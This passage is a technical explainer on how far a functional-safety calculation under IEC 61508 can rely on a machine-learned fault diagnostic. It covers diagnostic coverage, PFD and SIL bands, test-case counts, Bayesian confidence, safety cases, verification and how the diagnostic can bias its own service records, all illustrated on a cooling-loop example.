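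Asking people how much they trust the system is easier, but their answers may not reflect how much they check it. In the second life-support experiment, students who had seen the aid fail early gave it trust ratings that rose again with each block in which it was right. Yet they were still checking almost everything, which protected them when the aid failed again.

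## How much can a safety calculation rely on a learned diagnostic?

Engineers who give credit for a diagnostic in a safety calculation commit to relying on it when they design the plant and plan its tests, long before an operator can check a doubtful diagnosis against the thermometer.

Suppose the cooling loop has an automatic shutdown. A second flow sensor, separate from the controller's meter, feeds a small safety computer, which opens a circuit breaker to switch off the heat-producing equipment if the flow falls too low. If this sensor sticks at a normal reading, the shutdown no longer works, but operators find out only when the flow drops and the equipment stays on. A diagnostic supervisor that detects the stuck sensor gives technicians time to replace it.

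### From failure rates to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant needs less than about once a year, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the function is out of action at a given moment. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes, gives the bands:

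| Level | PFD |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

To estimate the PFD, engineers start with a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). They list each component, the ways it can fail, how often each failure occurs, and whether an automatic test would reveal it. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act, while a safe failure does not and may at worst trigger it needlessly. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, defines diagnostic coverage as

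DC = Σλ_DD / Σλ_D

where λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures of a component and λ_DD is the part that automatic diagnostics detect. Failures that technicians find in a proof test, the periodic manual check of the whole function, don't count towards coverage.

The remaining dangerous failures, with rate λ_DU, stay hidden until the next proof test. At time t after a test, the probability that one has already occurred is about λ_DU·t. It rises from zero to λ_DU·τ over a test interval τ, so the average is

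PFD ≈ λ_DU · τ / 2

The approximation holds while λ_DU·τ is small, and it assumes that each proof test restores the function to as-new condition.

Suppose a single channel (one sensor, one computer and one breaker) has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in 114 years. Technicians test it once a year (every 8,760 hours).

| Diagnostic coverage | Undetected failures per hour | PFD | Band |
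|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 60% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |

The boundary between the bands lies at a coverage of about 77%. An engineer who assumes 90% coverage when the true figure is 60% understates the PFD by a factor of four and claims a level that the hardware doesn't reach.

Detecting a failure also helps only if somebody acts on it. *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains formulas that add a term for detected failures, λ_DD times the average time to restore the function. With 90% coverage and an eight-hour repair, that term is a negligible 7 × 10⁻⁶. If the repair takes a month and the equipment keeps running meanwhile, the term is 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, which pushes the total above 10⁻³ and back into SIL 2. The same happens if an operator who no longer believes the alarms leaves one unanswered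 for a month.

A SIL requires more than a good PFD. The standard also limits the level according to the design's architecture, including how many hardware faults it can tolerate. Higher levels also require more rigorous development, as *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out. That requirement exists because, as Vatn notes, IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures. A sensor sticking is a random failure, but a classifier that never recognises stuck sensors has a systematic one, which will recur every time until somebody changes the design. The coverage figure in the PFD formula hides this difference by treating the classifier's misses as random.

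### How 90% accuracy becomes 60% coverage

Suppose a learned supervisor monitors the shutdown, and its developers test it on 100 recordings of each of five dangerous failures. The rates and results in this small FMEDA are invented.

| Dangerous failure | Failures per billion hours | Detected in the test | Detected rate | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor sticks at its last reading | 800 | 50 of 100 | 400 | 400 |
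| Sensor reads too high | 50 | 100 of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Sensor responds too slowly | 50 | 100 of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Computer output freezes | 50 | 100 of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Wire to the breaker breaks | 50 | 100 of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 of 500 | 600 | 400 |

The supervisor detects the failure in 90% of the test recordings but only 60% of the dangerous failures that will occur in use, because it is weakest on the most common kind, a stuck sensor. The controller keeps the flow steady, so a stuck sensor gives much the same reading as a healthy one.

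Published accuracy figures can be even further from coverage. In the launcher study by Basora and colleagues, the classifier that named faults was 94% accurate, but the detector before it detected only 66% of the faults. For the single channel above, 94% coverage would give a PFD of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and 66% coverage would give 1.5 × 10⁻³. Even the 66% would be a valid coverage figure only if the faults in the test occurred in the same proportions as in service.

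Coverage also depends on the alarm threshold. To bring this shutdown into SIL 3, the supervisor would have to detect about 72% of stuck sensors instead of 50%, and its engineers might achieve that by lowering the threshold. If it then checked the readings once a minute and raised a false alarm on one healthy check in 10,000, there would be about 53 false alarms a year, compared with one real dangerous failure in 114 years. The false alarms would probably come in clusters, because neighbouring checks share most of their data. If the operators respond by raising the threshold again, the supervisor will detect fewer stuck sensors than the safety calculation assumes.

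### Missed faults, false alarms and wrong isolations

A missed fault raises the PFD, as the table shows, but the PFD doesn't include false alarms. If a false alarm shuts something down, safety engineers track it separately as a spurious trip rate. False alarms can still be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, describe a railway whose signalling system trips without cause. Staff have to direct trains by hand until they regain an overview, and meanwhile they might let two trains onto the same section of track.

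The standard's safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected, can improve when needless trips increase. If the shutdown has 1,000 safe failures per billion hours, 600 detected dangerous ones and 400 undetected dangerous ones, the fraction is 80%. If the safe failures triple, it rises to 90%, though the equipment is no better protected. Lundteigen and Rausand note that engineers have debated whether the measure is suitable.

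Wrong isolation is the hardest error to see in a coverage figure, because a fault that is detected but wrongly located still counts as detected. The detector in Cruise's robotaxi, for example, registered the collision but got the side of the impact wrong.

Something similar can happen in a shutdown with two complete channels, A and B, either of which can switch the equipment off. If they fail independently, each with 90% coverage, the PFD of the pair is about (λ_DU·τ)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. Now sensor A sticks, and the supervisor notices that the two sensors disagree but blames B. A technician disconnects B and waits a month for the replacement, and during that month the only sensor in service is the stuck one. If this happens with 5% of detected failures, its contribution to the PFD is

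2 × (9 × 10⁻⁷) × 0.05 × 720 hours ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁵

which is about 250 times the figure for the independent pair. And 5% may be generous, since two sensors that disagree don't show which of them is wrong. The plant could avoid the problem by switching the equipment off whenever the channels disagree, at the price of more shutdowns.

For each dangerous failure, an assessment needs to state at least how often the supervisor misses the failure, how often the supervisor names the wrong part, and what the plant does in response. It also needs a separate count of false alarms on data from fault-free operation.

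### How many fault cases a claim needs

If the supervisor detects about 3,000 independent faults without a miss, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. This is because, if the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of detecting n independent faults in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. For other low miss rates, the number of faults that must be tested without a miss is about 3 divided by the target rate.

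| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no miss | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A coverage of 90% requires only the 29 cases in the first row. These cases have to occur in the same mix as in service, so about 23 of them should be stuck sensors. To support a 90% detection rate for each of the five failures separately, the engineers need 29 cases of each.

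If each shutdown has one dangerous failure in 114 years on average, 10,000 identical shutdowns would take about four months to produce 29 real faults and 34 years to produce 3,000. The maker of a widely used device could therefore measure a coverage of 90% from service records, but not one of 99.9%. The records would include the failures detected by the supervisor, which raise alarms, and the rest, which are found in yearly proof tests.

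The count also leaves out any failure that both the diagnostic and the proof test miss. If technicians test the shutdown by feeding the computer an artificial low-flow signal, they will never find a sensor blocked by dirt. In *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe a separate term for such failures, which adds to the PFD however often the test is run.

Developers who have few examples of faults are tempted to record each one many times. If they record 30 damaged sensors 100 times each, and the classifier always gives the same verdict on recordings of the same sensor, the 3,000 recordings count as 30 cases. A perfect score then shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%. In practice, the verdicts will not always agree. A rule of thumb from survey statistics is to divide the number of recordings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of recordings per sensor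 and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 recordings count as about 59 cases.

Engineers can simulate as many faults as they want. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier work on software testing, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But the result then depends on the software that runs the tests and on the method used to judge each answer. A simulator of the loop might represent a stuck sensor as a perfectly constant value, which is easy to recognise, while a real stuck sensor still shows some electrical noise. If the engineers think there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, running a million simulated faults will not change that probability.

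### A million years of testing

Researchers worked out the general limits of this kind of evidence for ordinary software in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

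Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to the same target takes only 16 days. Dangerous faults are also rare, occurring perhaps once in a century at a given plant, but the supply of realistic faults limits how fast testers can test a learned diagnostic, and somebody has to establish the right answer for each case.

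Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from a Bayesian direction. For an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A supervisor that has run for five years without a fault has a 50% chance of running for another five without one. This estimate is useful, but it falls far short of the confidence that a flight control system needs.

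Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the limit. In one set of data from a command and control system, testers increased the total test time almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the big faults early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failure. The problem is arguably worse for a classifier, because retraining it on one missed fault can change its output for faults it used to classify correctly, so the count towards 3,000 should start again.

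Some engineers have tried to calculate a failure rate without counting failures. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) applies a standard for safety sensors to a program that estimates distance. The method uses the statistical distribution of the program's outputs to check that dangerous values are rare enough, given how often the system requests an output. With a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and one request a second, only about three outputs in 10 billion may be dangerous. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to 6.3 standard deviations. The result depends almost entirely on the distribution still being normal that far out, which ordinary test data cannot confirm.

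The reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Later readers often attributed a fixed ceiling to the 1993 article, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading and called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. By these standards, 90% coverage for the cooling loop is a modest claim. The classic results are a reason to distrust a claim of 99.9%, but they still allow a safety calculation to give the diagnostic some credit.

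### What prior knowledge adds

Engineers usually know something about how a supervisor works and what its developers did, and Bayesian methods can combine that knowledge with test results. It is hard, however, to state that knowledge honestly. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a cautious approach in which an assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them.

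Suppose an assessor is 75% confident, before any testing, that the supervisor misses at most 1 fault in 10,000. Many probability distributions fit that statement. For the claim "misses at most 1 in 1,000", the least favourable one places the 75% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 25% just above 1 in 1,000. After n independent faults without a miss, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

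with θ = 0.75, ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001. It reaches 95% after about 2,050 cases instead of 2,995. Prior knowledge has saved a third of the work, provided that the 75% is sound.

Such a figure is hard to justify. A developer might cite a training method that has succeeded in ten earlier plants. After n successes in n attempts, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives an expected probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed, which is 92% here. But an attempt counts as a success only if the product met its target in service, and few developers have checked that.

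The assumption that the test cases are independent is another weak point. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt it. The table applies their approach to the supervisor. In the last column, the assessor assigns a 5% chance to the test outcomes being positively correlated, for instance because the test faults are all similar and easy.

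| Faults tested, all detected | Minimum confidence, no doubt about independence | Minimum confidence, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |

When the calculation allows for doubt about the tests, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls as testing continues, even if the supervisor never misses a fault. A supervisor that misses 1 fault in 10,000 should miss about three in 30,000. If it has missed none, the tests may have been too easy, or the people who scored them may have overlooked the misses. A few isolated misses can then justify more confidence than none, because they are evidence that the tests don't all repeat the same case.

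This is a worst case, and it assumes that even a good supervisor is imperfect. If the assessor's 75% refers instead to the chance that the software contains no fault at all, confidence keeps rising, towards a ceiling of about 94%. Salako and Zhao consider that reading reasonable for a simple reactor protection system but not for the software of a self-driving car, which relies on machine learning. A learned diagnostic also relies on machine learning, so the reading is not reasonable there either. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure, which is closer to what a plant's owner wants to know. The method makes the most of the available evidence, but more evidence is still needed.

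### Two channels with one blind spot

Plants often use a second channel because no single one is good enough. The calculation for two channels depends heavily on how often they fail together. Safety engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures, and Vatn's examples of such causes include bad maintenance, design errors and excessive stress. The usual model assigns a fraction β of each channel's failure rate to causes that disable both.

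With a β of 5% and a coverage of 90%, common causes contribute

0.05 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵

to the PFD of the pair, nearly 100 times as much as independent failures. The pair is still within the SIL 4 band. But the calculation assumes that the supervisor detects 90% of common-cause failures too. Many diagnostics work by comparing channels, and if dirt in the water makes both sensors stick at the same reading, there is no difference to detect. With no coverage of common-cause failures, their contribution is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the pair drops to SIL 3. A supervisor that has proved itself on thousands of single faults may be useless for the double ones that dominate the risk.

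Shared sensors create the same problem between the supervisor and the function it monitors. If the supervisor uses the shutdown's sensor to measure flow, a reading that is too high can disable the shutdown and also make the flow look normal to the supervisor. An engineer can find shared sensors like this on a wiring diagram.

Shared training data are harder to spot. Engineers might use two different classifiers in a plant and assume that if each misses 10% of faults, both will miss only 1%. Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested this kind of assumption by running 27 versions of an ordinary program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even versions with nothing in common tend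 to fail on the same ones.

Suppose one fault in ten is hard to diagnose, and each of two classifiers misses 82% of the hard faults and 2% of the others. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, both miss 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² of the faults, or 6.8%. Two classifiers trained on the same recordings would probably do worse, since both learned from the same wrong labels and neither saw the faults that nobody recorded.

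### A monitor for the monitor

The supervisor can also fail. Its program may hang or its data feed may freeze while the screen still shows "no fault". A second monitor could watch the first, but it could also fail unnoticed unless something monitors it.

For breakdowns of this kind, a few layers of checking are enough. Suppose the supervisor stops silently once in 100,000 hours and technicians check it only at the yearly proof test. The single channel loses protection assumed in the calculation only if the supervisor stops first and the channel fails afterwards. This sequence adds λ_DD·λ_M·τ²/6 to the PFD, where λ_M is the rate at which the supervisor stops, and raises it from 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. If a timer feeds the supervisor a recorded fault every day and checks that it raises an alarm, the addition becomes negligible. The timer can fail too, but protection is then lost only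 if three failures occur in a particular order.

Assessors still argue about how far to go in checking the diagnostics themselves. The consultancy Gofore (2025) says the next edition of IEC 61508 will clarify how to handle hidden failures in diagnostics, and hopes this will end the frequent disputes about "diagnostics of diagnostics". The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the new edition's expected date.

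However, the daily check shows only that the supervisor still recognises a fault it could already recognise, so it doesn't help with faults the supervisor has always missed. A detector for unfamiliar data might catch some of these, but its miss rate for faults that nobody has seen is also unknown, and if it was trained on the same plant data, it may miss the same faults. Each further learned monitor needs its own fault cases, so adding one takes no less work than adding the last.

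One way out is to end the chain with something too simple to need a monitor. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable architecture reduces the assessor's task to simple arithmetic. In the best-known version, a complex channel works beside one so simple that it may contain no design faults at all. The probability that both fail because of such faults is then at most

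P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

The multiplication is valid here, though it wasn't for the two classifiers. A perfect program doesn't fail even on hard inputs, so we don't need to assume that different inputs are hard for the two channels.

In the loop, the simple channel could be a few lines of code that read their own thermometer and open the breaker when the equipment gets too hot. If the learned supervisor achieves only 60% coverage, the main shutdown has a PFD of 1.8 × 10⁻³. With a 5% chance that the simple code has a design fault, the bound for the two together is about 9 × 10⁻⁵. Wear in the thermometer and the shared breaker has to go into the calculation separately. The 5% is still a judgement, but engineers can support it without 3,000 broken sensors, by reading the code, testing it and perhaps formally proving it correct.

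## How can a safety case justify a learned diagnostic?

A coverage figure is only one part of a safety case, which must also show that the supervisor checks for the right faults, that staff act on its alarms, and that the version in service is the one the engineers tested.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the supervisor detects a stuck flow sensor". Evidence is what establishes facts, such as a test report. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, and is the easiest part to leave out. For example, a report on 50 simulated stuck sensors supports the claim only if real sensors stick in the same way.

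### A safety case for an adviser

Suppose the owner of the cooling loop wants the supervisor to show operators why the valve is opening. The automatic shutdown and its yearly proof test stay as they are. The top claim is that the loop is no less safe with this display than without it. The context is a loop in steady operation, with trained operators and three listed faults: a worn pump, a clogged filter and a meter that reads low.

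| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong diagnosis can't disable the shutdown | Wiring diagram, and tests with false supervisor output | A shared sensor or power supply |
| Operators catch most wrong diagnoses | Simulator sessions that include wrong diagnoses | Operators were alert because they knew it was a test |
| A wrong repair costs time but harms nobody | Hazard analysis of each possible mix-up | A burst pipe that the supervisor labels "clogged filter" |
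| The display warns when no label fits | Tests with faults left out of the training data | Real unknown faults resemble the known ones more closely |

The safety case depends mostly on the third claim. If a technician cleans the filter when the pump is worn, the valve keeps opening, and there are still weeks to notice the mistake. If the flow falls too low, the shutdown acts. The owner therefore doesn't need to prove that the supervisor achieves any particular accuracy, although one that is often wrong would waste a lot of work.

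### What changes when the diagnostic earns credit

Now the owner wants the supervisor to watch the shutdown itself, and to test the shutdown every 30 months instead of every 12. At 60% coverage, the single channel has an undetected failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With 30 months (21,900 hours) between tests, the PFD is

4 × 10⁻⁷ × 21,900 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

which is the same as with yearly tests and no diagnostics. The supervisor has replaced three out of every five proof tests. If it actually detects nothing, the PFD is 1.1 × 10⁻², and the shutdown falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

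The top claim is now that the PFD stays below 5 × 10⁻³ with 30 months between tests. Supporting it requires several claims that the adviser's case did not need.

| Extra claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure list and its rates are right | Service records and expert review | The supervisor's own verdicts shaped the records |
| The supervisor detects at least 60% of the dangerous failure rate | Independent cases of each failure, weighted by rate | Many recordings of a few sensors, or simulated faults that are too easy |
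| Staff repair a detected failure within eight hours | Maintenance log | False alarms have taught staff to wait |
| The supervisor can't stop unnoticed | A daily test with a recorded fault | The test runs on a copy, not on the live program |
| The tested version is the one in service | Change records | Retraining, or a new type of sensor |

When a credited supervisor shows nothing, the calculation treats that as evidence that the shutdown works, whereas an adviser that shows nothing leaves operators in the same position as before they had it.

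The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI tools that aviation organisations use. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, it proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety work without this check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

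### No complete specification of the right cause

Engineers normally verify software against a specification of what it should do. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) states that nobody can specify the correct output for every input except in the most trivial uses of machine learning. Diagnosis is even harder to specify because the correct answer also depends on what the diagnosis is for. When fragments of a pump bearing clog the filter, "clogged filter" is correct for one purpose but inadequate for another.

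Burton uses a contract instead. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where A is a set of assumptions, M(i) is the system's output and G is a set of guarantees. For the adviser, the assumptions might be that the controller has held the flow steady for ten minutes, that the gauges other than the flow meter are accurate, and that at most one listed fault is present. The guarantee might be that the display shows no more than two causes and that the true one is among them. Engineers can test this. But a worn pump together with a clogged filter falls outside the assumptions, so the safety case needs another answer for it, such as a procedure for the technician.

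Since nobody can test every input, Burton requires the system to meet its requirements on a set share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Rare faults barely affect this share, so engineers need a separate target for each dangerous failure, which Burton's framework allows. He also warns that any measured failure rate is an approximation, because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input will occur.

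### From the fault list to the training data

A hazard analysis lists the faults that the supervisor must detect. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace "detect a stuck sensor" to the lines of code that do it. With a neural network, the trace ends at weights that people can't interpret, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Measures of test coverage also stop working, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100%.

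Engineers can trace each fault to recordings instead. The counts in this table are invented.

| Dangerous failure | Steady flow | Start-up | Standby pump running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor sticks | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Sensor reads too high | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| Wire to the breaker breaks | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The table shows that nobody has recorded a sensor sticking during start-up, which a total of 100 recordings per failure would not reveal. A full cell shows only that the network had examples to learn from, so engineers still have to test whether it learned anything useful from them.

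### What exhaustive checks and robustness proofs establish

The small decision tree for the cooling loop has two thresholds, −38 kPa for the pump-curve residual and −0.45°C for the heat-balance residual, and labels any case that passes both "clogged filter". The loop's equations give these residuals for a fault of any size, so an engineer can check the tree for all sizes at once, up to the point where the valve is fully open.

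| Actual fault | Sizes the controller can hide | Labelled correctly | Labelled "clogged filter" by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pump (pressure at zero flow) | 263 to 363 kPa | Below 325 kPa | 325 kPa and above |
| Low-reading meter (true flow when it shows 10 L/s) | 10 to 11.7 L/s | Above 10.47 L/s | 10.47 L/s and below |
| Clogged filter (resistance f) | 0.40 to 1.40 | All | – |

A few lines of algebra cover infinitely many cases, which no amount of testing could do. They also show exactly where the tree begins to have trouble with mild pump wear. The result holds for single faults without measurement noise, in a loop that obeys the equations. The proof is about the tree and the model, so it does not cover a leaking pipe.

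Listing every case soon becomes impossible as models grow. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have up to 16¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, so engineers need a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that there is none.

For neural networks, the usual target is local robustness: no change to a given input within a stated tolerance alters the label. Two neurons are enough to show how the proof works. Let r₁ be the hydraulic residual and r₂ the pump-curve residual, in kPa, and let the network compute

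s = max(0, −r₂ − 30) − max(0, r₁ − 10) − 5

where a positive s means "worn pump" and a negative one "clogged filter". The worn pump from the earlier examples has r₁ = 0 and r₂ = −63, so s is 28. Suppose each residual could be off by 15 kPa. In the worst case, r₂ is −48 and r₁ is 15, which gives s = 18 − 5 − 5 = 8. That is still positive, so no error of this size can change the label.

A pump with half as much wear has r₂ = −31.5, so s is −3.5 and the label is "clogged filter", which is wrong. Errors of up to 3 kPa can't raise s above −0.5, so the wrong label is provably robust to them. A proof of robustness therefore doesn't show that the label is correct.

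Solvers can also check stronger properties, such as "every residual pattern of a worn pump gets the label worn pump", if somebody can write the pattern down. This is feasible for three residuals, but not for a raw window of 14 signals with 100 readings each, because nobody can define the set of windows that contain a worn pump. Size is another limit, because each neuron of this kind is either active or not, so a hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) notes that existing verification tools analyse one network at a time, so they don't show how an error in one network affects the next.

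### Which evidence survives retraining

After a year, the engineers have new recordings and want to retrain the classifier. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that if a model keeps improving, its behaviour moves away from what engineers rigorously tested, which undermines the earlier verification.

The hazard analysis, wiring diagram and repair times remain valid after the network is retrained because they don't depend on its weights. The engineers must redo the work that does, which includes the detection rates, alarm thresholds, calibration and robustness proofs. They also need some new test cases, because if they choose among several retrained versions by their scores on the old test set, the chosen version's score will be biased upward.

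Engineers could run both versions of the diagnostic side by side, without acting on the new version's output, and investigate every disagreement. This is an easy way to find new false alarms, but it reveals little about missed faults, because dangerous failures are rare at any one plant and both versions may miss the same ones.

Aviation regulators have so far avoided much of the problem by freezing the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will at first approve only models that don't change after deployment. EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis even when only the computer that runs the model changes. But a plant can't freeze a model it doesn't control, and Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on language models that an outside company may update without notice. A diagnostic built on such a model would need either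 a contract that fixes the version or a copy that the plant runs itself.

### Finding the cause of the diagnostic's own failures

When the supervisor misses a stuck sensor, the engineers have to find the root cause of the miss. In Burton's account, a gap in the training data or a limit of the model's design leaves a weakness, and certain inputs trigger it. The model then gives a wrong output, which leads to a failure if later checks don't catch it.

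Fahmy (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, looks for what triggers a network's failures by grouping the inputs on which it fails. His HUDD method calculates how much each neuron contributed to each wrong output and clusters the resulting heatmaps. SAFE clusters features of the failing images without examining the network. SEDE describes unsafe images as logical conditions on a simulator's settings. He evaluated the methods on seven networks from the car industry.

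Fahmy calls the groups "root cause clusters", but a cluster only shows what the failing inputs have in common. Suppose engineers cluster 50 cases in which the diagnostic missed a stuck sensor, and 40 of them come from periods of very steady flow. An engineer still has to work out the reason, which is that a stuck sensor looks healthy while the flow doesn't change. HUDD would select similar recordings for retraining, but this would hardly help, because the signal doesn't contain the information needed to tell a stuck sensor from a healthy one. Changing the flow slightly once an hour would help, because a stuck sensor's reading would stay the same.

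SETA attributes failures to modules instead. It suits pipelines where, for example, one network detects a fault and another isolates it. Chowdhury and D'Souza disturb an input, such as by adding fog to an image, and run the whole pipeline on both versions. Each module has rules about how its two outputs should relate, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. For the loop, one rule might be that 1 kPa of extra noise must not change the label. A module's score is based on how often it breaks its rules in runs where the whole pipeline fails, divided by the total for all modules.

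The main test used a railway vision system in which a detector finds objects and passes some of them to classifiers that read signs and signals. Under fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. These scores are hard to interpret because, by the paper's formula, they are shares that should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.25 under one kind of noise and 1.05 under changed brightness.

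The rules also have a serious gap. The detector passes if what it finds in the foggy image is a subset of what it found in the clear one, so a detector that loses a speed sign in the fog breaks no rule. If the published algorithm registers a failure at all, it adds the mismatch to the score of the sign classifier, which should have run and didn't. This resembles the smearing in contribution plots, where part of the blame falls on a healthy component.

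In a check on three image classifiers, SETA's accuracy estimates were within two percentage points of the true values. It misidentified the least accurate classifier, though the two lowest accuracies differed by less than 0.2 points. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete and that the dependencies observed in the recorded runs may not be causal. Consistency tests are also insufficient for a diagnostic, because a classifier that always output "worn pump" would pass them all.

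### When the diagnostic helps to write its own record

The failure rates in a safety case usually come from service records. If the supervisor's verdicts influence those records, the records can omit its mistakes.

Suppose 10,000 identical shutdown systems run for about 11 years, a billion hours in total, and have 1,000 dangerous failures. The supervisor detects 600. Technicians find the other 400, all stuck sensors, at the yearly proof tests. They record on a maintenance form whether each sensor failed in service or was damaged in the test, and the form has a suggested answer based on the supervisor's log. If the log contains no alarm, the suggested answer is "damaged in test", which doesn't count as a dangerous failure. Technicians accept the suggestion half the time.

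| | Actual | According to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Detected failures | 600 | 600 |
| Undetected failures | 400 | 200 |
| Diagnostic coverage | 60% | 75% |
| PFD with yearly tests | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Band | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

Nobody has falsified anything, but the shutdown now appears to meet a higher safety level. In general, if the supervisor detects a share d of the failures, and a share r of the missed ones drops out of the records, then

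apparent coverage = d / [d + (1 − d)(1 − r)]

If r is 1, the apparent coverage is 100% whatever the true coverage. If the supervisor then deteriorates and detects only 30% of failures, the recorded rate of dangerous failures falls from 600 to 300 per billion hours, and the equipment appears more reliable than before.

Retraining can make this circularity worse. Suppose the adviser for the loop mislabels 30 of 100 low-reading meters as worn pumps, and its labels go into the database without correction. The adviser then scores 100% on these cases when measured against that database. A new version that labels all 100 correctly scores 70%, and the developers might well reject it.

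The remedy is an independent audit, in which people establish the cause without seeing the supervisor's verdict, using evidence the supervisor didn't use, such as the dismantled sensor. Suppose the records contain 250 sensors marked "damaged in test", of which 50 really were. A laboratory that examines 50 of the 250 at random should find about 40 that failed in service. That puts the number of hidden failures at 200, give or take about 25, and restores the coverage estimate to about 60%. If each examination takes ten hours, the audit takes around 500 hours, which is modest for a fleet of this size. Even a careful laboratory will miss a few failures, because some sensors that stick only when hot will work on the bench.

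Auditing equipment that nobody suspects is far more expensive. At a random moment, about one shutdown in 570 has a hidden failure, so inspectors would examine hundreds of healthy ones for each failure they found. Proof tests already provide this audit, provided that they exercise the real sensor and technicians record the results independently. But the credited supervisor was meant to allow less frequent proof tests. With 30 months between tests, a failure stays hidden for 15 months on average instead of six, and so does the evidence that the supervisor missed it.

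### What the rules require so far

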